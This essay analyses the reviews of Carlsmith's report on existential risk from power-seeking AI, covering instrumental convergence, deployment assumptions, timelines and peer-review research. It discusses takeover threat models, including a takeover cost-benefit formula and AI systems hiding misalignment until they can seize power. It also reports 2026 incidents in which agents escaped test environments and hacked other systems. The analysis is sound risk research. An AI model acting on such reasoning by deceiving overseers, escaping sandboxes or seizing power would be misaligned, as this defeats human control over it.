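When Carlsmith published the reviews, he summarised each reviewer's main objections in a few phrases. Those summaries contain about 51 separate points. An objection might identify a factual error, which is a statement that can be shown to be false, or a gap in the argument, where the report is unclear, lacks support or omits something. It might also reflect a difference of judgement, where the reviewer weighs the same considerations differently from Carlsmith.

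| Kind of objection | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0 | – |
| Gap: unclear concept | 5 | Lifland wanted to know what strategic awareness is |
| Gap: weak support | 4 | Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence |
| Gap: omission | 10 | Nanda wanted more about human bias |
| Gap: structure of the argument | 7 | Soares thought survival also needed several things to go right |
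| Difference of judgement | 25 | Wallace expected APS systems to take longer |

Another reader could easily put five or six of these points in a different row, and the summaries leave out some objections from the full reviews. The most reliable number in the table is the zero for factual corrections. The closest to one was Anonymous 1's objection to an analogy. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than could build APS systems. Open Philanthropy had asked reviewers whether the report was clear and persuasive, though, and hadn't asked anyone to check its sources.

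The clearest admission of a mistake concerns one of Carlsmith's replies. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who is 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for very powerful AI should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. A larger drop would mean claiming to know a lot about how two outlandish hypotheticals differ. In the comments under the reviews, Carlsmith admitted that he had read this "wrongly, and too quickly" as a rule for any starting probability, and he promised to edit his reply. The correction hardly affected his forecast, because he was only 65% sure about the trillion. He still gave APS systems a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, while Kokotajlo gave them 50%.

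### Concepts that reviewers found unclear

In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said "permanent disempowerment" was the idea that most needed clarifying, because the whole report is a forecast of it. He saw two obvious cases, one in which AI systems kill everyone and one in which an AI government imprisons or persecutes people. Carlsmith replied that he mostly imagined outcomes close to these. He added a case in which nobody persecutes humans, but they lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their own ends, especially in space.

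Garfinkel also couldn't tell how humans were supposed to lose power. They might lose it gradually, as different groups of AI systems each took a little control over the years, or all at once in a single disaster. The difference affects premise 5, since people have more chances to reverse a slow loss. Carlsmith said he would like to be clearer about this. He put most weight on two possibilities. In one, a few AI systems gain a decisive advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in less than about five years, without any coordinated rebellion, because people respond to bad incentives and fail to cooperate. This answer would have been very useful to a reviewer estimating premise 5, but Carlsmith gave it in the margin of a finished review.

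Garfinkel then described a borderline case, an AI system that looks after people well but resists being switched off, like a benign dictator. Carlsmith was inclined not to count this as disempowerment if humans could still direct a lot of resources as they wished. This rough test is surprising because people could lose the ability to change their government and still not count as disempowered.

Three reviewers had trouble with the concept of strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls a system strategically aware if it could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can, and uses this understanding when it makes plans. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models only the Go board. Lifland wanted a clearer account of the concept, and Thorstad wanted to know how much of the world a system had to understand. For example, a system might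 know what extra computing power would do for it but not how a government would react if it stole some.

In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he thought much of the argument depended on this property. To deceive people for years, a system would need extremely advanced long-range planning, which he thought much harder to build than a human-level language model. He also found the line between planning and strategic awareness fuzzy. Carlsmith answered that planning is using a model of the world to pursue objectives, and strategic awareness is how sophisticated that model is. His answer separates the two ideas but doesn't resolve Thorstad's question about scope, and people who answer that question differently could reasonably give very different probabilities for premise 1.

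Garfinkel proposed a shorter definition of an APS system, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that only answer questions, since they could make such predictions without pursuing anything. He also objected because he had deliberately tied "advanced capability" to today's world, so that an APS system might turn out to be fairly weak in a future with much better defences. He did like that Garfinkel's version would require developers to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

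Premise 4's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is precise, but, as Garfinkel complained, it covers very different events. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet the pandemic came nowhere near ending human control. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how close the world is to disempowerment. The threshold is still somewhat useful, because companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent a failure that large, and if one happened anyway, those reasons would not have been enough. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was somewhat ambiguous but kept it.

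### Is power-seeking a natural way for AI to fail?

The reviewers' most serious objection was about instrumental convergence, because the argument uses it twice. As Thorstad explains in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, people who worry about AI say that systems will seek power because it helps with many different goals, and that alignment is difficult because it's hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with. If the claim about power is weak, both steps lose support. In his review, Thorstad asked Carlsmith for more of a positive argument for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

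Garfinkel accepted the traditional claim that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan involves harmful ways of gaining power. He doubted Carlsmith's version, that a system which misbehaves at all because of its objectives will probably also seek power. He imagined trainers who punish an AI system for anything close to violence and for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door and not fire exits in general. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still never hurts anyone, so it is misaligned without seeking power.

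Carlsmith called this a useful kind of example. He suspected it worked because "don't use fire exits" is a rule about how to act, whereas the usual worry is about systems that try to bring about an outcome. He had meant his definition to cover both, and he told Garfinkel that this was "worth further clarity on my part". He also granted that his argument might be needlessly roundabout. He had argued that objectives are hard to get exactly right and that anything less leads to power-seeking, when he could have asked directly how hard it is to train power-seeking out of a system.

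Garfinkel's toy car shows why the number of objectives that favour power may not matter much. The car first turns its engine on or leaves it off. If the engine is on, the car then chooses a speed at each of several steps. With 10 speeds and 5 steps (invented figures), the car has

10⁵ = 100,000

possible paths with the engine on and only one with it off. An objective picked at random would almost certainly favour turning the engine on. With 100 speeds there are 100⁵, or ten billion, such paths. But a trainer who wants the engine off has to teach the same single lesson in both cases, and the lesson hasn't become any harder.

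Real systems have many ways to gain power, so a trainer can't punish each one separately. Garfinkel still thought that if training always punished coercion, only an enormous failure of generalisation could produce a system that conquers the world. He also thought the in-between stages, such as clumsy attempts at conquest, would be easy to spot. Carlsmith replied that he was mainly worried about trainers rewarding good behaviour that had a bad motive, rather than visibly bad behaviour. A system trained to do science might come to want knowledge above everything else, realise that people would stop it from killing to get more, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

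Garfinkel was also uneasy about describing AI systems by their objectives. He gave the example of a couch potato, who understands what power is and makes plans, such as considering the gym and deciding to stay in. Someone who thinks of an AI couch potato as a set of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, will think it almost impossible to build, like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object without making it move. But Garfinkel saw no sign that human couch potatoes depend on such a delicate balance.

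Carlsmith answered that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thought the hard part was building a couch-potato-like system that also outperforms people at science or military strategy, because it would have many more opportunities to gain power easily. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are quite like couch potatoes, and that it isn't hard to imagine improving their science without making them want power more.

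The report points out that building a plane that flies is easier than building one that flies safely. Garfinkel agreed but added that some failures are much less natural than others. Anyone can make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible manufacturer will make them by accident. He thought it was an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the example and replied that people see power-seeking as a natural failure because of instrumental convergence. He added that if this claim is false, the outlook is much better.

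Carlsmith's reply brings the discussion back to Thorstad's request for a positive argument, and evidence from human behaviour provides little of one. Carlsmith observes in the report that human power-seeking fits the claim. Garfinkel objected that humans would seek power whether or not the claim was true, because evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI developers would almost never reward it. Levinstein thought humans aren't especially power-seeking. Either objection weakens the evidence, although the two reviewers disagree about human nature.

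Carlsmith conceded more in a later post that mentions his exchange with Thorstad. He wrote that instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that systems will seek power on the inputs they actually receive, and that we must also judge how well developers can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances. He had meant to do this in the report's long section on the difficulty of such control, but he now described that section as a catalogue of challenges, not a direct argument. Thorstad had said that something close to such an argument was missing.

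### Would control come with capability?

Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system, and he doubted developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers would have to learn to control the dangerous systems before they could build them, which would partly solve the problem. Anonymous 1 thought developers might need better control over AI decisions before they could make systems more capable. Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve the basic alignment problems anyway, since a system that doesn't do roughly what its users want is useless.

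Carlsmith's main answer, already in the report, was that machine learning often lets people build a system that performs a task long before they understand how it does so. A system that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power would still be very useful before then, so usefulness doesn't settle the matter. Wallace had a serious alternative picture of how AI would develop, so the disagreement is largely one of judgement. It's a little surprising that he still gave premise 3 a probability of 30%, not far below Carlsmith's 40%. His view seems to have affected his estimate of when APS systems would arrive much more than his estimate of how hard they would be to align.

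### What the reviewers thought was missing

Aschenbrenner wanted more attention to the many other AI systems that would exist alongside a dangerous one. He expected specialised programs to defend computers against hacking and rival armies' systems to fight each other. He found it implausible that many different systems would fail in the same way and then cooperate. Carlsmith replied that they wouldn't have to cooperate, and that they could easily fail in the same way, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

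Carlsmith then divided Aschenbrenner's hope into two cases. In the first, people learn to build aligned APS systems that can compete with the misaligned ones. He thought this would be excellent but perhaps too difficult, especially if making a system safe also made it slower or more expensive. In the second, people can't build aligned systems but stay competitive through other advantages, such as better security or control over computer chips. He considered this a temporary fix at best and thought it was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

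Aschenbrenner believed that governments could stop a rogue system by controlling computing power, since the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith answered that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. He added that the system could buy, steal or hide what it needed, and that governments might not agree in time that they had to act.

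Levinstein asked for more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, which would decide Carlsmith's first case. He also wanted the report to consider that people might voluntarily hand power to AI systems and that humans have advantages besides intelligence. Carlsmith does mention one such advantage in the report, that people built the world's infrastructure to suit humans.

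According to Carlsmith's summary, Nanda thought the discussion of deployment focused too much on developers rationally weighing the pros and cons of releasing a system, and too little on bias. A firm that has spent years on a product may persuade itself that the product is safe, even if a neutral assessment would favor waiting. Aschenbrenner thought people tend to be too cautious instead. He pointed out that regulators had suspended a Covid-19 vaccine over very rare side effects, and that no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus, although this could have brought vaccines months earlier. Carlsmith found this helpful but cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make viruses more dangerous, as a case of too little caution. So more attention to bias would have improved the report without obviously raising or lowering its estimate.

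Anonymous 2 thought the report neglected people who misuse AI deliberately. Carlsmith had excluded misuse on purpose, to concentrate on systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. But the two dangers are connected. A serious crime committed with AI, even if no system was misaligned, could frighten governments into regulating AI, which would also make an AI takeover less likely. Leaving misuse out of the total is reasonable, but misuse still affects the probabilities of premises 4 and 5.

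Anonymous 1 was optimistic that warning shots would prevent large failures. Carlsmith gives three reasons in the report not to rely on them. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If they punish a system for lying, for example, it may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at hiding bad behaviour, so the warnings could stop while the danger grows. Third, some developers will take the risk even when everyone knows about it. Nanda wanted warning shots to be a separate step in the argument, so that reviewers who disagreed about them could express their disagreement as a number.

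Aschenbrenner also asked how much of the risk a few more decades of technical work could remove. He thought a funder needed to know this, because its money might do more good elsewhere if the danger was mostly bad luck. Carlsmith agreed that the question was important but said it was outside the project's scope.

### Would the loss of human power be so bad?

Aschenbrenner doubted premise 6 partly because of a point about conditional probability. He expected people to fight hard against an AI system with terrible aims, and usually to win, so the cases where they fail to stop a system would mostly be ones where its aims are tolerable and nobody tries very hard. He compared the result to a disfavoured political party winning power. Carlsmith accepted that such cases were possible, but thought that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people would badly want to stop the process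 and be unable to.

Two reviewers thought human control might be bad. Tarsney, by Carlsmith's summary, found it plausible that humans should have given the systems power and hadn't. Garfinkel imagined people enslaving AI systems or creating ones that suffer, and thought that losing power by accident might then be morally better than keeping it. Carlsmith had written in the report that sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be right, but that people should choose it knowingly. He and these reviewers were judging how good possible futures would be, and more evidence about AI would help only a little with that.

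### Did the text change?

Open Philanthropy told reviewers that their answers would help Carlsmith improve the next version. Comparing the April 2021 draft with the June 2022 arXiv version is an imperfect way to check this, because Carlsmith kept editing the online draft. It includes his note from May 2022, so it isn't an exact record of what the first reviewers read. The questionnaires help somewhat, since Garfinkel's copy contains the six premises and Carlsmith's credences, which match those in the arXiv version.

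The introduction, the definitions, the discussion of catastrophe, the explanation of the credences and the appendix are almost word for word the same in Carlsmith's draft and on arXiv. One possible difference is in a footnote about how low his total could go. The draft and Garfinkel's questionnaire give about 0.1%, while machine-read copies of the arXiv text give about 1%. Such copies can easily lose a decimal point, and 0.1% makes more sense because Carlsmith's central estimate already fell to about 1% at times, and entering low values for all the premises at once should give less than that.

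Carlsmith also replaced "unintentionally" with "involuntarily" in the last paragraph, where the draft had described humanity as "permanently and unintentionally disempowered". The change, which appears in the arXiv version, could reflect his exchange with Garfinkel about *The Age of Em*, in which Carlsmith raised the case of humans losing power through trades they had agreed to. Such a loss would be unintentional but arguably voluntary, so the new word would exclude it. But he kept "unintentional" in the discussion of premise 6, which suggests that he wasn't revising the concept.

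A better test is to look in the arXiv version for things that people had asked for.

| Who | Request or complaint | arXiv version |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Clarify permanent disempowerment | Premise 5 has the same wording |
| Aschenbrenner | Treat strategic awareness in more detail | Same definition and examples |
| Nanda | Discuss timelines more | Still a brief section, and Carlsmith refers readers to other reports |
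| Anonymous 1 | Far more people can emit greenhouse gases than could build APS systems | The climate comparison remains, and this isn't among the differences Carlsmith lists |
| A forum reader | Explain where the investigation changed Carlsmith's mind | No such section |

Carlsmith had told the forum reader that he would consider adding this, and meanwhile gave some examples in the comments. He had come to think that systems without planning or strategic awareness might do more of the economy's work than he had assumed, and that whether competition would make developers careless was a harder and more empirical question. The arXiv version doesn't include these examples. Its acknowledgements add one name, Sara Fish, who helped with formatting and the bibliography.

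Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews came too late to affect the June 2022 text. The first ten reviews came in time, and Carlsmith answered Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner at length, but those answers seem to have had almost no effect on the report. The arXiv version still has the original argument about instrumental convergence, without his concessions to Garfinkel. The links at the top of that version lead to a video, slides and an audio recording, but not to the reviews.

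Leaving the premises alone made sense because later reviewers and the superforecasters then answered nearly the same questions as the first group, so readers can compare their numbers. If Carlsmith had redefined disempowerment in 2022, the older answers to premise 5 would have been about a different claim. But he could have added an appendix of objections and concessions without changing the premises, just as he added a note about his own estimate.

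### Why 5% became more than 10%

Carlsmith gave no reason in that note for raising his estimate. Seven of the first ten reviewers had given totals below 5%, and their median was 2%, so he can't simply have moved towards the typical reviewer. If the reviews raised his estimate, it must have been because of the pessimists' arguments.

Faster progress in AI is another possible cause, but it can't explain the whole change. Even if Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his other credences would give

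0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%.

Adding the percentage point or two that he allowed for routes outside the six premises would bring this to at most 9.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about something else.

Premise 5 is the one Carlsmith is most likely to have revised. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do enormous damage but still be weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith told him that he was thinking of revising the premise, and he made a similar point when Aschenbrenner hoped that a frightening failure would lead to a worldwide ban. If there are few such systems, people probably couldn't stop an AI system that had already done $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith's credence in premise 5 would have to nearly double to bring the total above 10% on its own, but smaller changes to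 several premises would also be enough. For example, 80% on premise 1 and 65% on premise 5 would bring the total to 10.3%.

So a review probably contributed to the higher estimate, though the only evidence is that Carlsmith was considering such a change before he announced the new figure. He could have settled the question by publishing new credences for the six premises. Critics can't tell from "more than 10%" alone which premises he had changed his mind about.

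## What did the reviews miss?

It is fairer to count a fault as a miss only if none of the twelve reviewers raised it and either Carlsmith later conceded it or events exposed it. If a reviewer raised the fault but the text stayed the same, the review still worked, and the problem was in the revision.

A low credence isn't a mistake just because the event happens. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events should expect about one of them to occur. What happens can still be evidence for one forecaster over another, but a single outcome can't prove either of them wrong.

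The test also finds only some of the misses, since there may be faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Would seizing power be worth the risk?

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) complained that people who argue for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI system that isn't yet overwhelmingly powerful. He called his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. Such a system might want power, understand how to get it, and still decide that trying isn't worth the risk.

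*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the requirements for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its goals must be of a suitable kind, and its overall incentives must favour the attempt. The paper also assumes that the system judges its own chances reasonably well.

The incentives are easy to write down. Let a successful takeover be worth 100 to the system, a failed one 0, and continued cooperation with humans *c*. If *p* is its chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if

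*p* × 100 > *c*.

If *c*, the value of cooperation, is 60, the system needs a better than 60% chance of success. If it expects its developers to delete it next week, *c* may be close to 0, and even an attempt with little chance of success makes sense. Instrumental convergence establishes only that the system would be better off with the power (100 is more than *c*), not that the gamble is a good one.

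In the 2021 report, Carlsmith wrote that a misaligned agent will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes this passage as an example of the standard worry. But other things, such as the risk of failure, may not be equal.

A commenter under the 2024 essay told Carlsmith that other people had been making this point for some time. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had written in 2023 that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he was unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. In the same year, Thorstad had separated the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will seek it. He noted that the first claim is true even of toddlers and toads. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, had argued in early 2024 that an AI system could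 get very rich through trade and law, so it would have to compare that option with conquest.

The commenter accused Carlsmith of leaving the calculation out of the report. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't, and the commenter withdrew the criticism and apologised. The report has a section on controlling a system's circumstances, in which Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob who only wants money for himself. Bob does the work because he gets paid for it, can't access the company's bank account, and would face legal trouble if he stole. If Bob were a much better hacker, these arrangements might fail.

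The report's definitions also allow for deterrence. An AI system that is motivated to seize power but never finds it worthwhile counts as practically PS-aligned, since it doesn't seek power on any input it actually receives. So the problem is how Carlsmith argued for his credences, and the six premises don't need to change. He conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report.

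#### How close did the reviewers come?

Carlsmith's summaries of the twelve reviews don't include the objection that an AI system might weigh a takeover and decide against it. Two reviewers came close to raising it. Thorstad asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he made the sharper version of his criticism in public after his review. Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato, a planner who understands power but mostly doesn't pursue it.

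In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, though, Garfinkel was mainly thinking of a different reason for restraint. He expected training to make systems averse to harmful actions, so that a system which considered killing its user would react much as a person does to a repulsive suggestion: "Well, I'm not going to do that." Such a system would refuse even if it were certain to succeed. The system in the cost-benefit argument lacks this aversion and holds back only because its odds of success are poor, so it may act when they improve.

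Carlsmith's own replies contained most of the missing argument. He told Garfinkel to consider what the couch potato would do if some kinds of power became easy enough to get. In his replies to Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said that if AI progress was fairly slow and many systems existed, he expected complicated trade and bargaining between humans and misaligned systems that weren't yet extremely powerful. He called this "a source of comfort". This is quite close to the argument Barnett made more than two years later.

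By the strict test, the reviews missed this, but only narrowly. Carlsmith later cited Garfinkel's review as an example of earlier criticism in the same area. The reviewers had found the weak part of the argument but hadn't identified exactly what it lacked. A second round of questions might well have revealed it.

Correcting the fault wouldn't necessarily lower Carlsmith's 5%. Deterrence should make weak systems behave, which reduces the chance of early damage. But if systems attempt a takeover only when they expect to win, their attempts are more dangerous and people get fewer warning shots. Credence in premise 4 should then be lower, and credence in premise 5 higher. In 2024, Carlsmith thought the traditional argument works best for systems that could take over very easily in many different ways, because *p* is then close to 1 and almost any ambitious goal makes the attempt worthwhile.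 He didn't think there was a very clean argument about weaker systems.

### Does the danger begin at deployment?

Premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and premise 4 is about "deployed" systems doing damage. Both suggest that somebody first has to decide to deploy a dangerous system. A commenter on Carlsmith's post of the reviews thought this was the biggest weakness in the argument.

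The reader tested software hundreds of times on a laptop before deploying it. The laptop was more powerful than the production server, had very little internal security because it had only one user, and held a key to several other servers. The reader wouldn't know whether an AI system was aligned before testing it, and "once I test it, it's too late". Even if most developers isolated their tests carefully, one careless person would be enough.

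In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Nobody had decided to release the agents into those systems. The incidents show that a model can affect the outside world before anyone has judged it fit for use, which was the reader's concern. They don't establish that the agents sought power, since an agent may break into another computer just to finish its assigned task, and they came nowhere near a loss of human control.

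Among the reviewers, Lifland came closest to the reader's objection that a system can do harm without being deployed. He pointed out that the premises leave out cases where people deploy a system that doesn't look attractive to deploy, but those cases still involve deployment.

Some reviewers relied on testing as a safeguard. Aschenbrenner found long-term deception implausible partly because a system would have to appear harmless throughout training and "extensive testing". Garfinkel expected people to notice clumsy early attempts at conquest. Both arguments work only if the test is safe. The 2026 incidents give Garfinkel some support because the companies did find out what had happened, but companies can't disclose escapes they never noticed.

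Carlsmith hadn't ignored the problem completely. His report briefly discusses unintentional deployment, and in his replies to Aschenbrenner he imagined an AI system that hacks its way out, copies itself onto the internet and quietly starts making money. He thought the world might never deal with such a system and might just have to live with it, as it does with many other problems. He could also keep his wording by defining "deployed" to cover any use in which a system can reach the outside world, including a badly isolated test.

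However, that definition would change how one should estimate premise 3. People would deploy a system only if it passed its tests or seemed useful enough for them to overlook the results, but a system could escape during a test without meeting either condition. Careful developers would also test far more often than they release products, which would give a badly isolated system more chances to escape.

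This is the clearest of the three misses, because events have exposed the fault and the twelve summaries contain only a related point from Lifland. An unpaid reader spotted the fault, and could comment on the reviews only because Carlsmith had published them.

### Were the long timelines a mistake?

Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. These estimates now look too low. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they can break into well-protected computer networks in tests.

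Current systems arguably have the advanced capability and planning that an APS system needs. Strategic awareness is harder to judge from outside, because a system that can explain what it would gain from more computing power may not use that knowledge when it plans. Even so, with 44 years left, any of the three numbers would be very hard to defend today.

The Brier score is a standard way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

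| Forecaster | Credence in premise 1 | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Soares | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wallace | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Suppose a funder initially trusted Carlsmith and Wallace equally on this question. If premise 1 turns out true, the funder should favour Carlsmith's model by 65 to 10, or be about 87% confident that it was the better one. That is a sizeable shift but well short of proof, and it concerns only one of six premises.

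The speed of progress is stronger evidence than the fact that APS systems become feasible. If Wallace's 10% is spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, only about 1% falls in the first five years. Carlsmith might have been surprised too, since he put the chance of APS systems arriving by 2030 at only 20%.

#### Why the report's timelines got so little scrutiny

Carlsmith's long timelines don't count as a miss by the panel, because Soares and Kokotajlo both expected APS systems sooner than he did, and Nanda asked for more discussion of timelines. Carlsmith had spent less than a page on the likelihood of APS systems by 2070, and relied mostly on reports by two colleagues, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, to support his estimate.

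The questionnaire made this worse because it had no question about Carlsmith's reasons for the 65%. Garfinkel wrote "30%" with no explanation. Aschenbrenner explained a little more, saying he expected APS systems to come well after other very capable AI. But he added that he was "not an expert in this" and would have liked Carlsmith to describe what AI would look like before APS systems arrived.

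A reviewer who wanted to check the 65% therefore had to go to the other reports, as Kokotajlo did. Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, and when people could afford it. Kokotajlo later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median date of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions.

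In the comments under the reviews, Kokotajlo argued that extending language models' performance trends to much larger systems already gave impressive results. He also expected new abilities to appear as the systems grew, as the ability to learn a task from a few examples had. Carlsmith agreed that the trends would probably continue for a while but doubted how much they implied about APS systems. He suggested mathematics and logical reasoning as a possible weak point, citing results from DeepMind's language model Gopher, though he noted that other results were relevant too. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest areas.

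Kokotajlo's record since then supports him on this. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, a scenario by a team that Kokotajlo led and Lifland belonged to, calls his 2021 predictions about AI in 2026 "shockingly accurate". That is a good reason to take his timelines seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his 95% on premise 5, which depends on how people respond to a disaster.

#### What the reviewers think now

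Aschenbrenner changed his mind the most publicly. In 2024, after working at OpenAI, he argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027. In 2021, he had given APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070. The two terms differ, and he had expected APS systems to arrive later than human-level AI, but the change is still large.

It also affects more than premise 1. If he had given that premise 100% and kept his other answers, his total would have risen only from 0.5% to about 2%. But he had said his longer timelines were an important reason for his optimism about alignment, because people would have more experience and better tools by the time the dangerous systems arrived. Without the extra decades, his 40% on premise 3 is also less well supported. His review had already mentioned one worry that the essays share, the danger of China getting advanced AI first.

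Garfinkel's review has held up better than his 30% estimate because he wrote down what evidence would matter. He doubted that planning would emerge on its own in large networks, and thought the most relevant evidence would be models that performed "dramatically better" with more time to think. He also thought a simple feedback loop, in which each step depends on the one before, might be enough. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and do much better on hard problems as a result. By his own standard, this is evidence that planning can emerge from training. Readers can work that out from his review without asking him, which they couldn't do if he had given only a number.

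### Would machine-learning researchers have done better?

More technical reviewers would probably have done slightly better on timelines. The two reviewers with the most obvious technical backgrounds gave high answers on premise 1. Anonymous 1, a software engineer in an AI research team, gave 90%, and Anonymous 2, a computer scientist, apparently gave more than 99%. Two people are too few to prove anything, and academic field was a poor guide to the philosophers' answers, which were 10%, 55%, 75% and 75%. In forecasting contests and surveys, AI researchers have also underestimated progress, but less badly than superforecasters.

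More of them might also have helped by explaining their numbers. Someone who trained language models in 2021 could have said whether the trends Kokotajlo relied on were likely to last, and what was holding the models back in mathematics. But Open Philanthropy would have had to ask for these explanations, and it didn't do so in the questionnaire.

They would have been less likely to notice the missing cost-benefit argument. Gallow and Thorstad are philosophers, and the gap was in the reasoning about what a rational agent would do, which doesn't require knowing how to train an AI.

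Asking reviewers a direct question, such as "How could this system cause harm before anyone decides to release it?", might have helped more than adding another reviewer. The assumption about deployment seems like the best argument for choosing reviewers with practical experience, since the reader who challenged it was thinking about an ordinary working day with a laptop and some servers. But Anonymous 1 also worked with software for a living, and Carlsmith's summary of that review doesn't mention the safety of tests.

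## What do experiments show about anonymous, signed and published reviews?

All twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report seem to have overlooked that an AI system could do serious harm before anyone deployed it. Experiments suggest that journal referees normally miss problems of this kind. Most of the experiments used medical papers, and none tested commissioned reviews of AI risk reports, so applying the results here takes some judgement.

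### How many planted errors do referees find?

Researchers usually test referees by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many they notice. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports noticed two of the eight on average. Nobody noticed more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of research on refereeing.

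A larger experiment had much the same result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

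Some of these reviewers also received training, which helped only a little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials' results varied a lot. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors. A funder would probably gain more by adding reviewers than by training them.

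How much more depends on the faults. If every reviewer independently had a 25% chance of noticing each fault, three reviewers would together find

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

of them, and twelve would find 97%. But suppose that half the faults are fairly easy, with a 48% chance of being noticed, and the other half are hard, with a 2% chance. The average reviewer still finds a quarter of them, yet twelve reviewers together find only about 61%, and nearly everything they miss is hard. The assumption about deployment looks like one of the hard faults, since all twelve reviewers missed it.

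One careful reader probably misses a lot in a conceptual report too, but the figure of two in eight doesn't apply. Nobody knows how many faults Carlsmith's report contains, so we can't calculate what share the reviewers found. Many of its weak points are also matters of degree, unlike whether a trial assigned its patients properly. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, which is a little worrying here because Carlsmith's report consists largely of context.

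A funder could run a version of this experiment by giving some reviewers a draft with a deliberate error, such as a credence that plainly doesn't take the earlier premises into account or a definition that changes halfway through. The funder would tell them about the error afterwards. The experiment would at least show how closely people read a long argument when nobody has asked them to look for mistakes.

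### Does signing change a review?

Godlee and colleagues also chose at random which reviewers had to sign. The two groups that signed noticed an average of 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, and the two that didn't sign noticed 2.1 and 1.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the authors' names didn't help reviewers find more weaknesses either, though it made them less likely to recommend rejection. Open Philanthropy couldn't have hidden Carlsmith's name, because he had already posted his draft.

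The BMJ then tested signing on 125 real submissions in early 1998, as reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999). Each paper went to two reviewers, one of them chosen at random to be named to the authors. Two editors who didn't know which reviewer was named scored the reviews from 1 to 5, on points such as whether the comments were constructive and well supported. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06. Signing had a clearer effect on willingness to take part, since 35% of the people asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

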